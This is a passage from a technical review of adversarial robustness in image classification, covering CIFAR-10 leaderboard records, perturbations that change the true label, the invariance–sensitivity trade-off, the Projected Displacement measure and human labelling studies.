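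The images were not a fair sample, because they were chosen because the network got them wrong. The network misclassifies 6.32% of unperturbed test images, so it got 632 of the 2,629 wrong without any attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If that means percentage points, as it presumably does, they were right on about 89% of the originals. By this calculation, the perturbations account for 6.6 of the 9.5 points of human error, and the other 2.9 come from pictures that people misread anyway. AutoAttack's standard routine skips images that the classifier already gets wrong, so some of the 727 invalid images may be untouched photographs unless Bartoldson and colleagues changed the routine.

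Low resolution is also a problem, because people may recognise an animal in a blurred picture of 32 × 32 pixels from a few dark pixels around the head. A perturbation that hides those pixels might not hide the animal in a larger photograph, so the ambiguous images are weak evidence about other datasets. The deceptive images are stronger evidence because people saw a definite object of another class in them, but they make up only 2.8% of the test set.

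Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the 90.46% figure is also not a human robust accuracy. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network, and a search for images that fool people would presumably fool them more often. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, because attacks on a different network would have produced different images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is more cautious and attributes the plateau only partly to invalid images. Still, there is good reason to expect some ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and others that attacks fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust, so the share of invalid images may well grow as networks improve.

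Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%. But AutoAttack does not select for label-preserving perturbations. Many of the 727 images could have a different perturbation that also fools the network but preserves the original class, and removing those images would leave these failures out of the score. If the attacker may submit only label-preserving images, the network's accuracy on all 10,000 images could be anywhere from 73.71%, if all 727 have such an alternative, to 80.98%, if none do.

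### The record since 2024

The 73.71% network is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the best model is the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network to suppress small variations in its internal features. An attack that approximates the gradient of this operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so the apparent gain evidently came from making adversarial images harder to find.

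The leaderboard may be out of date, since Bunzel found no model on it from after 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unperturbed images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it is not on the leaderboard. So the record is 74.97%, or 73.71% if only leaderboard entries count. Both figures are well below 84%, the maximum that Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts with existing generators.

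### Errors from ignoring real changes

In the one-pixel example, the classifier that switched at 0.5 missed a real change of class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance adversarial example, in which a small perturbation changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. The paper calls ordinary adversarial examples sensitivity-based.

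Let ε* be the length of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label. A classifier trained to be robust beyond ε* will keep its original prediction under that perturbation, but one trained only up to ε* can still misclassify images under longer perturbations that preserve the label, of which photographs have many. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length is imperceptible, so no single radius can include the random change and exclude the pineapple.

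A better distance would avoid the trade-off if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

They tested the trade-off on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, trying small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like it, within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

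| Limit on the change | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the program's successful images at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at the same radius never did. There were only 21 such images, so the difference is seven images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. That trend is more convincing than any single comparison.

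Even a certificate does not prevent such errors. One defence came with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would change the network's correct answer. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even on images where it should change.

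MNIST makes this kind of robustness possible because its digits are centred and tidy, which leaves gaps between the classes. Two digits of different classes almost always differ by nearly the full range at some pixel, so their ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.4 rarely overlap (the middle row of the one-pixel table). A network can also rely on features that happen to be predictive in this dataset. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

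Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images fills some of the gaps in the data. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, this made robustness at large radii harder to achieve and brought the networks' labels closer to people's. Networks trained at large radii still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues had only indirect evidence, from earlier work which found that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images suggest that 8/255 is sometimes enough. In one example they give from training, an ordinary ten-step attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would then teach the network to label that image "horse". They don't report how often this happens.

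*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the classifier's answer unchanged. According to the paper, it is an open question whether training against small perturbations improves resistance to these large ones.

### Measuring direction instead of length

Muthukumar and colleagues try to build the true label into the allowed set. Their measure, Projected Displacement, asks how far a perturbation moves an image towards other classes. For an image x, they take reference images x̃ from every other class in the training data. Each reference gives a direction u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖. The Projected Displacement of a perturbation δ is the largest value, over all references, of

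max(δ·u, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖),

where β is ½ by default. The numerator is the distance that δ moves the image towards the reference, and moving away counts as zero.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, with x = (0, 0) and the references at (4, 0) and (0, 2). Pixel values can be negative here to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Perturbation | Length | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
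| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (−3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |

A limit of 1 allows the first value to rise by up to 2 and the second by up to 1. Only the pixel box limits how far they can fall. The allowed set is always convex, so an attack can project onto it.

With β = ½, a limit of 1 falls exactly halfway from x to each reference image, so the allowed set contains the points closer to x than to any reference image. This is a nearest-neighbour rule in ordinary ℓ2 distance. It classifies photographs poorly, and the allowed set has the same errors. Muthukumar and colleagues also define an exact version, which replaces β‖x̃ − x‖ with the distance to the true class boundary in each direction. The true labelling would then be perfectly robust at a limit of 1, but computing the measure would require knowing the true label of every possible image.

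Their first test used ImageNet. For a photograph of rose hips, they compared four changes with the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255. Projected Displacement was 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change to another class. The change of class correctly scored highest, although a limit of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur. They then applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths to 5,000 images. No ℓ∞ radius could include most of these corruptions while excluding changes of class. A limit on Projected Displacement could do so about as well as one on DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity, and it needs no pretrained network.

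This test was easy because each class-changing perturbation was the difference between two entire photographs. Subtle changes are harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so its Projected Displacement can reach 1 only if a reference image lies within about 3.5 of the original. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are typically about 20 apart. A limit of 1 would therefore probably exclude few, if any, of Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images.

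Muthukumar and colleagues also re-evaluated six robust ImageNet classifiers by running AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and then projecting the perturbed images onto the set that Projected Displacement allows. The table gives three of the results.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ limit alone | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Muthukumar and colleagues' procedure cannot establish that the increase comes from removing unsafe perturbations, which is how they interpret it. Imposing a limit after the search weakens an attack, as it did for sparse perturbations, and they note that adapted attacks often give lower figures. They also set a very tight limit of 16/255, or 0.063, which allows a perturbation to cover only about 3% of the distance to any reference. Most of the perturbations it excludes could still preserve the label.

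Two refinements each changed robust accuracy by at most a point. One counts only the main object's pixels, and the other tightens the limit towards similar classes, such as two breeds of hound.

The choice of reference images matters more in principle. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 per class, spread out to represent the class, which gives 49,950 directions for each ImageNet picture. Adding references can only shrink the allowed set. In the two-value example, removing the reference at (0, 2) would leave upward movement unlimited, so an attacker could move the input up past that point with a Projected Displacement of zero.

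*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also replaces the ball with a shape that depends on the data. It adapts randomised smoothing by adding more noise along the directions where an image's neighbours vary most, so the certified region is an ellipsoid that is longest in those directions. Its example of a meaningful change is a lesion in an X-ray that grows or shrinks slightly. Because the region's shape depends on variation in the data and not on the labels, the certificate could guarantee the wrong answer if a larger lesion would mean a different diagnosis.

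### Asking people

Human studies could settle which perturbations preserve the label, but many measure something else, such as whether the perturbation is visible. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure in which participants view 50 real and 50 attacked images and rate how strongly each has been modified. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey on whether people can detect perturbations of 1/255 to 8/255 in bird photographs. Neither measurement establishes whether the label is preserved, because people may notice a perturbation and still recognise the bird, or see a different bird without noticing the perturbation.

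For the concept-based attack on pictures of a particular corgi, Zhang and colleagues had five annotators vote on the more relevant question of whether the original and adversarial images showed the "same item". This is stricter than a label check, since a picture of a different corgi would fail even though its class is the same.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines attacks on a CIFAR-100 defence that combines predictions from several resolutions. Some perturbations within 8/255 made human viewers, as well as the model, see a road instead of a house or a mountain instead of the sea. The note reports that this happened "not infrequently" but gives no rate, so it supports Bartoldson and colleagues' observation but doesn't help establish how often such changes occur.

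Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers categorize images as people do. Reznik used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two classes for each. The study's four classifiers predicted individual choices with 48.6 to 51.3% accuracy, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them with 85.0 to 86.8% accuracy.

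The first range is not as bad as it sounds. If the two options were the two classifiers' answers, one classifier was right whenever the other was wrong, so their average had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much more closely than the rest, but none did. The high agreement among participants means that most of the pictures had a class that people could recognise, and at least one robust classifier was confidently wrong on each of them.
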